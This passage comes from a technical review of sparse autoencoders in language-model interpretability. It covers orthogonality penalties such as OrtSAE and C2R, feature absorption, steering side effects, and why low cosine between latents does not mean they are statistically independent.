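| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE explained 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK on both models. That means its reconstruction error was 4% higher on Gemma and 3% higher on Llama, while Matryoshka's was 20% higher on both. But OrtSAE had less than half as much absorption as BatchTopK. Matryoshka had much less still, even though its directions were less orthogonal than OrtSAE's, so nearest-neighbour cosine is a poor predictor of how much absorption remains.

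The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller still. On layer 12 at an L0 of 70, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.0779 for BatchTopK and 0.0786 for OrtSAE. The gap was widest at an L0 of 40, where OrtSAE's increase was about 2% larger than BatchTopK's. This fits the example with two features, in which the orthogonal dictionary does worst when it can't use a second latent, but the differences are tiny and come from single training runs.

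The composition rate is the share of the variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains. The meta-SAE here had a quarter as many latents as the original dictionary, so it could copy one direction in four exactly and explain about 25% of the variance even if the directions had nothing in common. On Gemma, the composition rate fell from 0.490 to 0.340, which means the apparent sharing above that baseline fell by more than half. But a penalty that pushes directions apart tends to lower the composition rate whether or not the new directions are better features, so the absorption result is more convincing.

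The percentages in the paper's abstract come from layer 12 at an L0 of 70, not from the layer-20 experiments in the table. They are 65% less absorption, 15% less composition, a 6% improvement in spurious correlation removal, and "9% more distinct features". The last figure is the share of OrtSAE's latents that were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. Korznikov and colleagues counted a latent as unique if its cosine with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. A random direction would nearly always pass this test too, so passing it does not show that a latent is a real feature.

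The penalty can split a specific latent into several more general ones. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for the word itself and one for royal titles in general. Another, for "jaw", decomposed into directions for the word, the mouth, and the letters "aw". These parts are easier to reuse, but representing "jaw" takes three latents instead of one. Since L0 is fixed on average, the extra two leave fewer active latents for everything else.

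### Tests with and without a gain

Several comparisons come from SAEBench, a public collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Its test of spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong clue, such as a person's gender when it should be identifying their profession. The test sets the latents for gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then identifies the profession. OrtSAE scored 0.014 higher than BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 20 and 0.048 higher on Llama. It also scored slightly higher on targeted probe perturbation. Chanin later found that better autoencoders can score lower on both tests, so these gains are hard to interpret.

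On three other tests, OrtSAE did about as well as BatchTopK:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on them.
- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity, for example by replacing what the model has stored about the city of Tokyo with the equivalent for Paris, and checks that other attributes stay the same.
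- In automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of each latent, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

The RAVEL result matters most here because, of the three, it comes closest to testing isolated intervention. The average latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour fell to about a third of its former value, but changing one attribute without disturbing others became no easier.

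### C2R and a second look at OrtSAE

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, designed a penalty that depends on both directions and activations. For each latent i, it finds the nearest neighbour j in a random chunk and takes their cosine ρ, or zero if the cosine is negative. The penalty is the average over latents of

ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over a whole batch of inputs. Looking at the whole batch makes a difference because an L1 penalty doesn't distinguish between one latent that fires on 100 inputs and two that fire on 50 each. The sum of norms does, since it is √100 = 10 for the single latent and 2 × √50 = 14.1 for the pair.

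As an example of absorption, suppose a batch has 100 inputs, with the parent feature present on 25 and the child on 5 of those. With separate latents, the norms add up to √25 + √5 = 7.24. With full absorption they add up to √20 + √10 = 7.63, so the sum of norms discourages full absorption, which an L1 penalty rewards. But if the child's latent takes over only a third of the parent's strength on the shared inputs, the sum is 7.07, lower than in either other case, so norms alone would favour some absorption. The factor ρ² prevents this, because it makes the whole penalty zero when the directions are orthogonal. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption only under a condition that excludes mild cases like this one. In their trained autoencoders, 88% of the absorbed pairs met that condition.

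Their experiments also test OrtSAE independently. The table gives averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 100, except for the share of dead latents, which they report separately for the same layer. The KL score is 1 if the model's output probabilities are unchanged, and 0 if they are as wrong as when the activations are set to zero.

| Design | KL score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | Dead latents |
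|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.90% |

OrtSAE again cut absorption by more than half, and its effect on the KL score was within the variation between runs. But it left about 3,000 of 65,536 latents dead, compared with about 40 for BatchTopK. This drawback doesn't show up in explained variance, and some of the "unique" latents in the original paper may have been dead ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that a uniform penalty can push rare latents away from useful directions before they have settled. C2R applies a smaller penalty to latents that fire rarely or weakly, which may be why fewer of them died. Its advantage over OrtSAE on absorption is within the margin of error.

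The benefit also depends on how much absorption there is to remove. On Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK's absorption rate was only 0.007, and OrtSAE lowered it to 0.003.

Jin and colleagues then varied the strength of their penalty. As they raised its weight from 0.1 to 5, the average nearest-neighbour cosine fell from 0.29 to 0.10, while the KL score stayed at 0.963 or 0.964. At a weight of 10, the cosine fell to 0.08, just below the 0.09 for random directions in this dictionary, and the KL score fell to 0.952, so the remaining error grew by 29%. The part of the penalty that acts on activations is a more likely cause of this damage than the angles themselves, because combining C2R with OrtSAE lowered the cosine further, to 0.07, with a KL score of 0.962.

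### Penalising shared parts

Low pairwise cosines can hide a direction that is a mixture of many others. A direction made of eight orthogonal parts in equal amounts has a cosine of only 0.35 with each of them, yet the eight together reconstruct it perfectly. Levinson's joint training method targets this case. A small meta-SAE learns to rebuild the decoder directions of the main autoencoder, and the main autoencoder pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds well. If eᵢ is the squared error in rebuilding direction i, the penalty is the average of

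exp(−eᵢ / σ²)

With σ² = 1, a direction contributes 1 if the meta-SAE reconstructs it perfectly and 0.37 if it captures none of it. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder and five for the meta-SAE. In this case, the meta-SAE has 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions.

Levinson chose among nine settings on GPT-2 large mainly by co-firing. The best one lowered the mean absolute φ by 7.5% and raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the activations with reconstructions increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder. A milder setting lowered φ by 3.5% and raised reconstruction error by 1.8%.

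The 7.5% figure may overstate the reduction. It compares the new autoencoder with a baseline whose mean absolute φ was 0.00227, but Levinson also reports an average of 0.00215 for four other ordinary autoencoders. Against those, the reduction is only about 2%, unless the measurements differed in some way. Interpretability improved modestly. On a test in which a language model tries to tell real examples of a latent firing from altered ones, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. About 52% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary. In one clear improvement, a latent for the word "too" split into one for the meaning "excessively" and one for the meaning "also".

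At the strongest penalty setting, reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%, and co-firing rose by about 3% instead of falling. Levinson's explanation is that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even when they share something real. On Gemma 2 9B, the selected setting raised error by 8%, and its effects on co-firing were small and mixed.

### Separating the readout instead

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a constraint called bi-orthogonality, which can avoid the cost in the opening example. In this design, each general latent has its own small autoencoder for more specific concepts, which runs only when the general latent is active. A penalty pushes the encoder direction of each general latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of all the other general latents. This is meant to stop one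 latent's activity from changing another's value when the encoder runs on the autoencoder's own output.

The decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can satisfy bi-orthogonality exactly if the encoder directions are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each encoder direction then has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the other. Both features keep their true directions, and each needs only one latent. With more latents than dimensions, exact bi-orthogonality is impossible, and the average squared overlap has the same lower limit as in the Welch bound.

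It is unclear whether the penalty makes latents more meaningful. Muchane and colleagues removed it in a small experiment on Gemma's word vectors and saw no obvious difference in the features or their hierarchy, though they judged this by looking at examples. The penalty did reduce the number of dead latents, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found for OrtSAE. Muchane and colleagues did not measure the penalty's effect on reconstruction separately, so we can't tell from their design's good reconstruction whether bi-orthogonality makes reconstruction worse.

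### How costly orthogonality is

Soft penalties reduce accuracy only slightly on language models. OrtSAE increases error by 3% to 4%, less than a Matryoshka autoencoder does, and its effect on the language model's predictions is hard to detect. Levinson's method reduces accuracy more and has smaller benefits. Accuracy also fell more in the early test of Till's proposal, but that was a single quick run on a one-layer model.

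Part of the small increase in error may not reflect a worse dictionary. Hedging improves reconstruction when L0 is too low, and these comparisons use L0 values of 70 and 100, well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK's lower error could therefore come partly from blended directions that a better dictionary would not contain.

Low average error also doesn't mean that every feature is preserved accurately. Till's test measures whether reconstruction gets much worse, and by that standard near-orthogonality is a reasonable assumption for most of the dictionary. But if a few related features, most likely siblings in a hierarchy, have true cosines of 0.5 or 0.6, the penalty could distort all of them while barely changing the average error. OrtSAE brought the average nearest-neighbour cosine almost down to the level of random directions,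 so it must have separated most close pairs, whatever made them close. Finding out which of those pairs should have stayed close would require training OrtSAE on synthetic data with known overlapping features.

### Why lower cosine does not mean independence

An orthogonality penalty can make independent features look dependent. Suppose the two features in the opening example occur independently, each on 10% of inputs. If the dictionary uses their true directions, the latents are independent too. If the penalty changes the second direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), exact reconstruction needs both latents whenever feature 2 is present. Latent 1 then fires on 19% of inputs, and latent 2 never fires without latent 1. The cosine between the directions falls from 0.6 to 0, while φ between the latents rises from 0 to 0.69 and their total correlation rises from 0 to 0.28 bits.

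Correcting absorption can make latents more dependent. In the earlier example of a parent and child, absorption lowered φ from 0.40 to −0.11. Undoing it makes the two directions orthogonal again but also restores the φ of 0.40. If OrtSAE and C2R reduce absorption as their designers intend, some of their latents should be more dependent than before. Neither paper reports how often latents fire together.

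Someone who wants less dependence can penalise it directly. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) trains a single layer with a penalty on correlations between its outputs, and lists orthogonality of the weights as a separate, optional term. The paper notes that removing correlations only approximates statistical independence. The three latents A, B and C from earlier would incur no penalty, because each pair is uncorrelated, even though whenever two of them fire, the third does too. For a parent and child, any penalty on co-firing penalises the correct solution, in which the two latents fire together because the features do.

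## Can one latent be changed without affecting other concepts?

Changing one latent usually affects several concepts in the model's output. One cause is that decoder directions overlap, and an orthogonality penalty can reduce this overlap. But later layers can also combine directions that don't overlap.

### Steering, ablation and overlap

Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction d to the activation h, and the later layers run on the result, h + αd. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which subtracts zd from the activation if the latent's value was z. Researchers steer to strengthen a concept in the output, and ablate to find out what the model was using a latent for.

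Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.35, 0.94). Their cosine similarity is 0.35, about the average for nearest neighbours in the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Steering latent 1 with α = 10 also moves the activation 3.5 units along d₂. If a later layer detects the second concept by taking the dot product with d₂ and applying a threshold of 2, it will now detect that concept even though the text hasn't changed. Ablation has the opposite effect. If both latents are active with strength 10, the activation's projection onto d₂ is 13.5, and ablating latent 1 lowers it to 10. At a cosine of 0.11, roughly the average for *OrtSAE*, the same steering would move the activation only 1.1 units along d₂, which is below the threshold.

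This spillover may make some latents easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer refusal-related latents to raise a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary needed weaker steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering made the output incoherent. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a latent also strengthens its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. Because they measured only refusal, their results don't rule out that the latents that are easiest to steer also have the most side effects.

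Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, did measure side effects, for 300 latents in each of four models. After steering a latent, Duan counted how many frequently active latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. To a first approximation, a small push changes a later latent j by

Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ · d

where gⱼ is the gradient of that latent's value with respect to the earlier activation. The spread therefore depends on how much d overlaps with the directions to which later layers are sensitive. The angles between d and the other decoder directions are only a rough guide to this.

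In GPT-2 small, crowding predicted the number of later latents affected fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the dictionary's geometry hardly predicted this number. The best single predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B was how strongly a latent's direction directly affects the output scores.

Duan then combined several predictors to choose latents that should have few side effects for a given change in the output. In Llama, these latents had 26% fewer side effects than the latents predicted to be worst. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 small, where Duan used geometry alone, and 4% in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

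A latent's effect also varied with the text. The change in output scores on one text had an average absolute cosine with the latent's average effect of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, but 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2. Duan used the same steering strength in all four models, so part of this difference could come from how strong the steering was relative to each model's activations.

### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

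Suppose latent 1 represents "science", latent 2 represents "positive sentiment", and their directions are orthogonal. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activation's coordinates along them. If scientific writing in the model's training data was often upbeat, a later layer might compute the log-odds of a positive output as x₂ + 0.5x₁. Steering latent 1 by 4 would then raise these log-odds by 2 without changing x₂.

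Steering along (1, −0.5) instead would strengthen "science" and leave the sentiment log-odds unchanged. But this direction has a cosine of −0.45 with latent 2's direction. In this example, changing "science" without affecting sentiment therefore requires a direction that is not orthogonal to latent 2's, and a penalty that makes the directions orthogonal would hinder it.

The change in sentiment also may not be an error. If science and positive sentiment occur together in the model's training text, then perhaps making the output more scientific should also make it a little more positive. An intervention that changed only how scientific the output is would override this learned association.

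### An experiment with four known concepts

To test isolated intervention, one needs to know which concepts are present and measure all of them after each change. Mueller and colleagues did this with 382,884 sentences generated from a grammar, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence had labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
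- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 across versions of the training data. The test sentences had no such correlation, and the language models stayed the same, so any effect of the correlation had to come from training the autoencoder.

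The designs included ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, TopK autoencoders, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between two sentences' activations. For comparison, Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes with the correct labels.

One of their measures, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the latent that correlates best with each concept in the training data and averages these correlations on the test data. The others use a table of how important each latent is for predicting each concept:

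- Disentanglement is high if each latent is important for only one concept. A latent that is useful only for tense scores 1, one that is equally useful for all four concepts scores 0, and one with 90% of its importance on tense and 10% on voice scores 0.77.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which all the latents together predict the concept.
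- Explicitness is high if a simple predictor is enough.

Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every design, but completeness was low. Most latents tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. For most designs, a classifier improved little beyond about ten latents, but for ReLU autoencoders it needed more than 50 to reach that point.

The mean correlation coefficient was much lower for autoencoders than for probes. It also fell for most methods, including the probes, once the two concepts had a correlation above 0.5 in training. For sparse shift autoencoders, it did not fall until the correlation reached 1, when no examples in the data separated the concepts.

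### What steering changed

High disentanglement suggests that steering a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues picked the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as "past tense" or "science". They selected by effect rather than correlation because earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. They set the chosen latent to five times its maximum value in the training data, kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept.

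They summarised the results with two ratios. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. Independence divides the same intended change by the changes in the target concept from steering the latents for other concepts. Changes within a concept don't count, since making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative. The table gives the averages.

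| Design | Correlation in training | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

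A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes added up to four times the intended one. For each concept value, seven to nine values of other concepts could also change, so the average unwanted change was about half as large as the intended one. A latent that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, and one with no side effects would have an infinite score. The latents were therefore somewhat selective, but changing one still affected other concepts substantially.

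Mueller and colleagues point out that some latents did much better than average. The most selective one, in a sparse shift autoencoder for Pythia, scored 2.74. But in the other five Pythia rows, even the best latent in each scored below 1, so its total side effects were larger than its intended effect. For Gemma, the best scores ranged from 0.75 to 1.21.

The side effects were just as widespread when the concepts were uncorrelated in training, so correlated training data did not cause them. Scores at a correlation of 0.9 were mostly no lower than at 0.1, and repeating the experiment with a correlation between past tense and passive voice gave largely similar results. The ReLU autoencoders are a poor test of sparse codes because about half of their latents were active on a typical input. But the TopK autoencoders, which had more than 97% of their latents inactive, did no better.

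The probes are a possible source of error. Mueller and colleagues found that each performed no better than chance on the other concepts, but they checked this on ordinary activations. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on. The language models were also trained on natural text, where the four concepts are surely not independent, so some of the side effects could reflect real associations. In one example, steering "science" after the words "Once upon a time" made Gemma write about a girl born with heart disease. That story is more medical but also sadder than the unsteered one, which was about a box of pencils.

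Mueller and colleagues then steered two latents at once and found that the sum of their separate effects predicted the combined effect with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00. They call this property disjointness and interpret it as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. However, additive effects don't establish that the subspaces are separate, because if the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects will add up even for two directions with a cosine of 0.9. Additivity is still useful, because it lets someone predict the side effects of a combined intervention from separate tests.

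Side effects also appear on standard benchmarks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* strengthened latents that make a model refuse. The model became better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers but did worse on several unrelated tasks.

### A bound on interference

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a result that connects unwanted effects to the average overlap between directions. It assumes that the activation is x = Dz and that later layers read each latent by taking a dot product with its decoder direction. The readings are then Gz, where G = DᵀD. G has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between directions elsewhere, so increasing latent j by δ changes the reading of latent k by δ times the cosine between their directions.

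A matrix A turns the readings into output scores, and the usual softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Let Y be the output probabilities after the intervention if every reading were exact, and Ŷ the probabilities with interference. Averaged over the n latents that one could change,

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² [ E‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²(n − 1)μ ]

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector and μ is the mean squared cosine over all pairs. E‖(G − I)z‖² is the interference already present before the change, and δ²(n − 1)μ is what the change adds. If K latents are active at random, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the whole bracket becomes (n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²). Lowering the mean squared cosine then lowers the bound in proportion.

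The bound is not very informative for a large dictionary. The quantity (n − 1)μ is the total squared overlap between an average latent and all the others, and the Welch bound implies that it is at least n/m − 1, which is 27.4 for 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. In the earlier example, where latents form groups of ten and each pair in a group has a cosine of 0.35, the total is about 29.5. Removing all the crowding would lower the bound by only 7%.

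The theorem adds up tens of thousands of tiny overlaps that a real encoder's threshold would mostly filter out, so a few close neighbours could matter more in practice than the mean overlap. The penalty could also help more than this calculation implies if a trained dictionary's directions are bunched together in part of the space, because the total overlap would then be much larger.

The theorem doesn't contradict Mueller and colleagues either. If all the directions are orthogonal, the bound is zero, but A can still connect one latent to several concepts in the output. "Science" could raise the probability of positive words in both Y and Ŷ, and the error would still be zero.

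### Swapping names in a model adapted to its autoencoder

Miller and colleagues also tested an orthogonality penalty. They started with a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and fine-tuned it on activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The loss was the relative reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of squared dot products between decoder directions. To save computation, they calculated the penalty on only 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. They trained four versions, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

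They then placed each autoencoder inside the language model, so everything passing through that layer had to go through the latents. They kept the decoder fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the system on 395,000 maths problems. The results therefore apply to a version of Gemma 2 2B that had adapted to its autoencoder, not to the model Google released. They show that a model can learn to work with nearly orthogonal directions, but not that the original model's concepts can be changed one at a time. The version with λ = 0 went through the same fine-tuning, so adaptation alone does not explain the differences between versions.

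The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All four versions scored just below the range of 66.5% to 77.7% for models with 7 billion parameters trained on the same data.

For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that represented male first names. They tested every replacement of one name with another in 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 examples. Wherever the original name's latent was active, they set it to zero and set the new name's latent to 200. At this strength, the old name almost never appeared in the answer. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one, and accuracy on the problems was about the same.

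This is clear evidence that the inserted latent worked more reliably, but the evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how many tokens from the model's answer without the swap remained in the same order in its answer with the swap. They also measured how much the mix of active latents changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the mix is identical.

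| Penalty λ | Original tokens kept in order | Change in the mix of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.3% | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty, but the two weaker ones did worse on both measures. Each penalty had one fine-tuned model, and the error bars reflect variation between examples, not between training runs. A difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance during training.

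The strongest penalty mostly gave better results for other concepts too. When the researchers swapped animals, accuracy was 72.5% with it and 62.8% without it, and the answers kept 82% of their original tokens instead of 76%. When they swapped locations, the mix of latents changed less, but the share of tokens kept was about the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties made new names appear more often, and the two strongest removed old names more reliably.

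As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, keeping the right answer after a swap is also an easy test, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the person is called Mike or Jacob. A harder test would change a concept that affects the calculation and check that the answer changes accordingly. The strongest penalty also had a drawback, since that model used only about two thirds as many latents as the one without a penalty.

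One surprising swap replaced "Mike" with a latent for aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem correctly. The rest of the answer hardly changed, but the latent's effect depended on the context, because later layers turned the aquarium concept into a name that fit the sentence.

It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain without adapting the language model. *OrtSAE* does not adapt the model, and its more orthogonal directions did not make it easier to change one attribute of a city without changing the others.

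### Changing groups of latents

If a concept is spread over ten latents, changing one leaves the other nine as they were, which is a reason to intervene on the whole group. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such groups for Gemma 2 2B from a few prompts. For each prompt, they kept the five most active latents at every token in every layer, and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining latents as a module.

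The links are weak evidence by themselves. In a short prompt, two latents that each fire on only one token will have a correlation of 1 if they happen to fire on the same token. Deng and colleagues therefore tested the modules by ablating them. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the output.

They steered the model by ablating one module and strengthening another. When they ablated the "China" module and strengthened the "Nigeria" module, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They could also change the relation, so that the model answered the same question with "Chinese" instead of "Beijing", or change both at once. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

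| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Facts about countries, single latents | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The modules did clearly better than the most influential single latents. Part of this advantage may come from intervening in more places, because a module can span many layers while a single latent belongs to one. Deng and colleagues also chose by hand which modules represented each concept, with different rules for different tasks, so an automatic method might have lower success rates.

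Changing a group of latents can also affect other concepts. The model originally answered every question correctly. After Deng and colleagues ablated modules for facts about countries, it still answered other questions about countries correctly, and its accuracy on translation fell only to 93%. Ablating the verb modules lowered accuracy to 73% on countries and 64% on translation. The verb modules were also the worst at steering, so they probably contained latents that many tasks use.

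Other work supports combining latents, for different reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* steers several latents for a language across several layers at once, on the grounds that they normally fire together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining latents with similar representations steers better than selecting them individually. This result fits Khan and colleagues' explanation of why crowded latents need less force.

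Training can also build in dependence between latents. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argue that the usual sparsity objective treats latents as independent, which is a poor fit for refusal because refusal seems to depend on many parts of the activation at once. Their method builds a graph of which neurons are active together and encourages each decoder direction to give similar weights to linked neurons. When the model runs, a two-gate controller applies a set of these directions.

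On Llama 3 8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical system raised the paper's score for selective refusal by 20.1 points on one benchmark of harmful requests and 16.8 on another. Performance on harmless tasks held up, unlike in the earlier experiment on refusal latents. The gates may explain much of this difference, since a system that steers only when a request looks harmful can avoid side effects on other requests even if its directions are not isolated.

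## Which analyses assume independence, and how large are the errors?

The size of the error depends on the analysis as much as on the latents. The table shows how a correlation between two latents affects two common calculations when each latent fires on 1% of tokens. The first estimates how often the latents fire together, and the second is a regression that predicts an outcome from whether each one fires.

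| φ | Joint firings, relative to the independent estimate | Variance of each regression coefficient, relative to uncorrelated latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.3 | 31 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.7 | 70 times | 1.96 times |
| 0.9 | 90 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 50 times |

A φ of 0.3 makes the first calculation badly wrong but barely affects the second. Other analyses can fail even when φ is zero, because they assume that the effects of latents are additive.

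### Joint probabilities

Multiplying two firing rates to estimate how often the latents fire together requires statistical independence. If both fire on a fraction p of tokens, the definition of φ gives

actual rate / estimated rate = 1 + φ(1 − p)/p

At p = 1% and φ = 0.3, the independence estimate is 100 joint firings per million tokens, but the actual number is 3,070. The relative error grows as latents get rarer, and at p = 0.1% the same φ makes the estimate about 300 times too low. The mean absolute φ in Levinson's GPT-2 large dictionary is only 0.0023, but a positive correlation of that size between two typical latents there would still mean 73% more joint firings than estimated.

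Total correlation measures the error for a whole pattern of latents. It is the average of log₂(actual probability / product of the separate probabilities). In the earlier chain of 1,000 latents it was about 25 bits, so the product is typically too low by a factor of more than 30 million. Someone who used such products to flag unusual inputs could flag ordinary combinations of related latents.

### Regressions and probes

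A regression on several latents does not require them to be independent, but strong correlations between them make each coefficient harder to interpret. If a linear combination of the other latents can predict a share R² of a latent's variance, the variance of that latent's estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be with uncorrelated latents. This ratio is called the variance inflation factor. With only two latents, R² is the square of their correlation.

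Correlation between latents affects a regression's predictions much less than its coefficients. Suppose two latents have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99. They nearly always rise and fall together, so coefficients of 3 and 1 give almost the same predictions as coefficients of 1 and 3. The data determine the sum of the coefficients well, but the variance of the estimated difference is about 200 times that of the estimated sum. On new text from the same source, the correlation doesn't change how much uncertainty about the coefficients adds to the average prediction error. On text where the two latents are uncorrelated, that uncertainty adds 50 times as much.

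Checking pairs of latents can miss this problem. Suppose a parent latent fires on 1% of tokens, and exactly one of its ten equally common children fires with it each time. The φ between the parent and any one child is only 0.31. But the ten children together predict the parent perfectly (R² = 1), so the regression cannot determine the parent's coefficient.

Probes trained on latents have not done well, even though correlated latents should do little harm to a probe's predictions, by which it is usually judged. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds trained directly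 on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, choosing the best probe for each task on validation data. A latent-based probe won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding latent-based probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Latent-based probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

Peng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than dependence, which is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The results also depend on the baseline. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the latent-based probes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, but 8.7% of the time once the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

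### Ranking latents by association

Researchers often look for the latents behind a label by ranking latents by how strongly each is associated with it. This treats each association as if it were due to that latent alone. Suppose latent A has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and latent B is related to the label only through its correlation of 0.7 with A. If A is either on or off, B's correlation with the label is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B will then rank above a latent C whose correlation of 0.4 with the label doesn't depend on A.

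Kantamneni and colleagues found bystanders like B in real datasets. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. One latent distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Another latent, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Latents like these can reveal flaws in a dataset, though the researchers also found the punctuation problem with an ordinary logistic regression.

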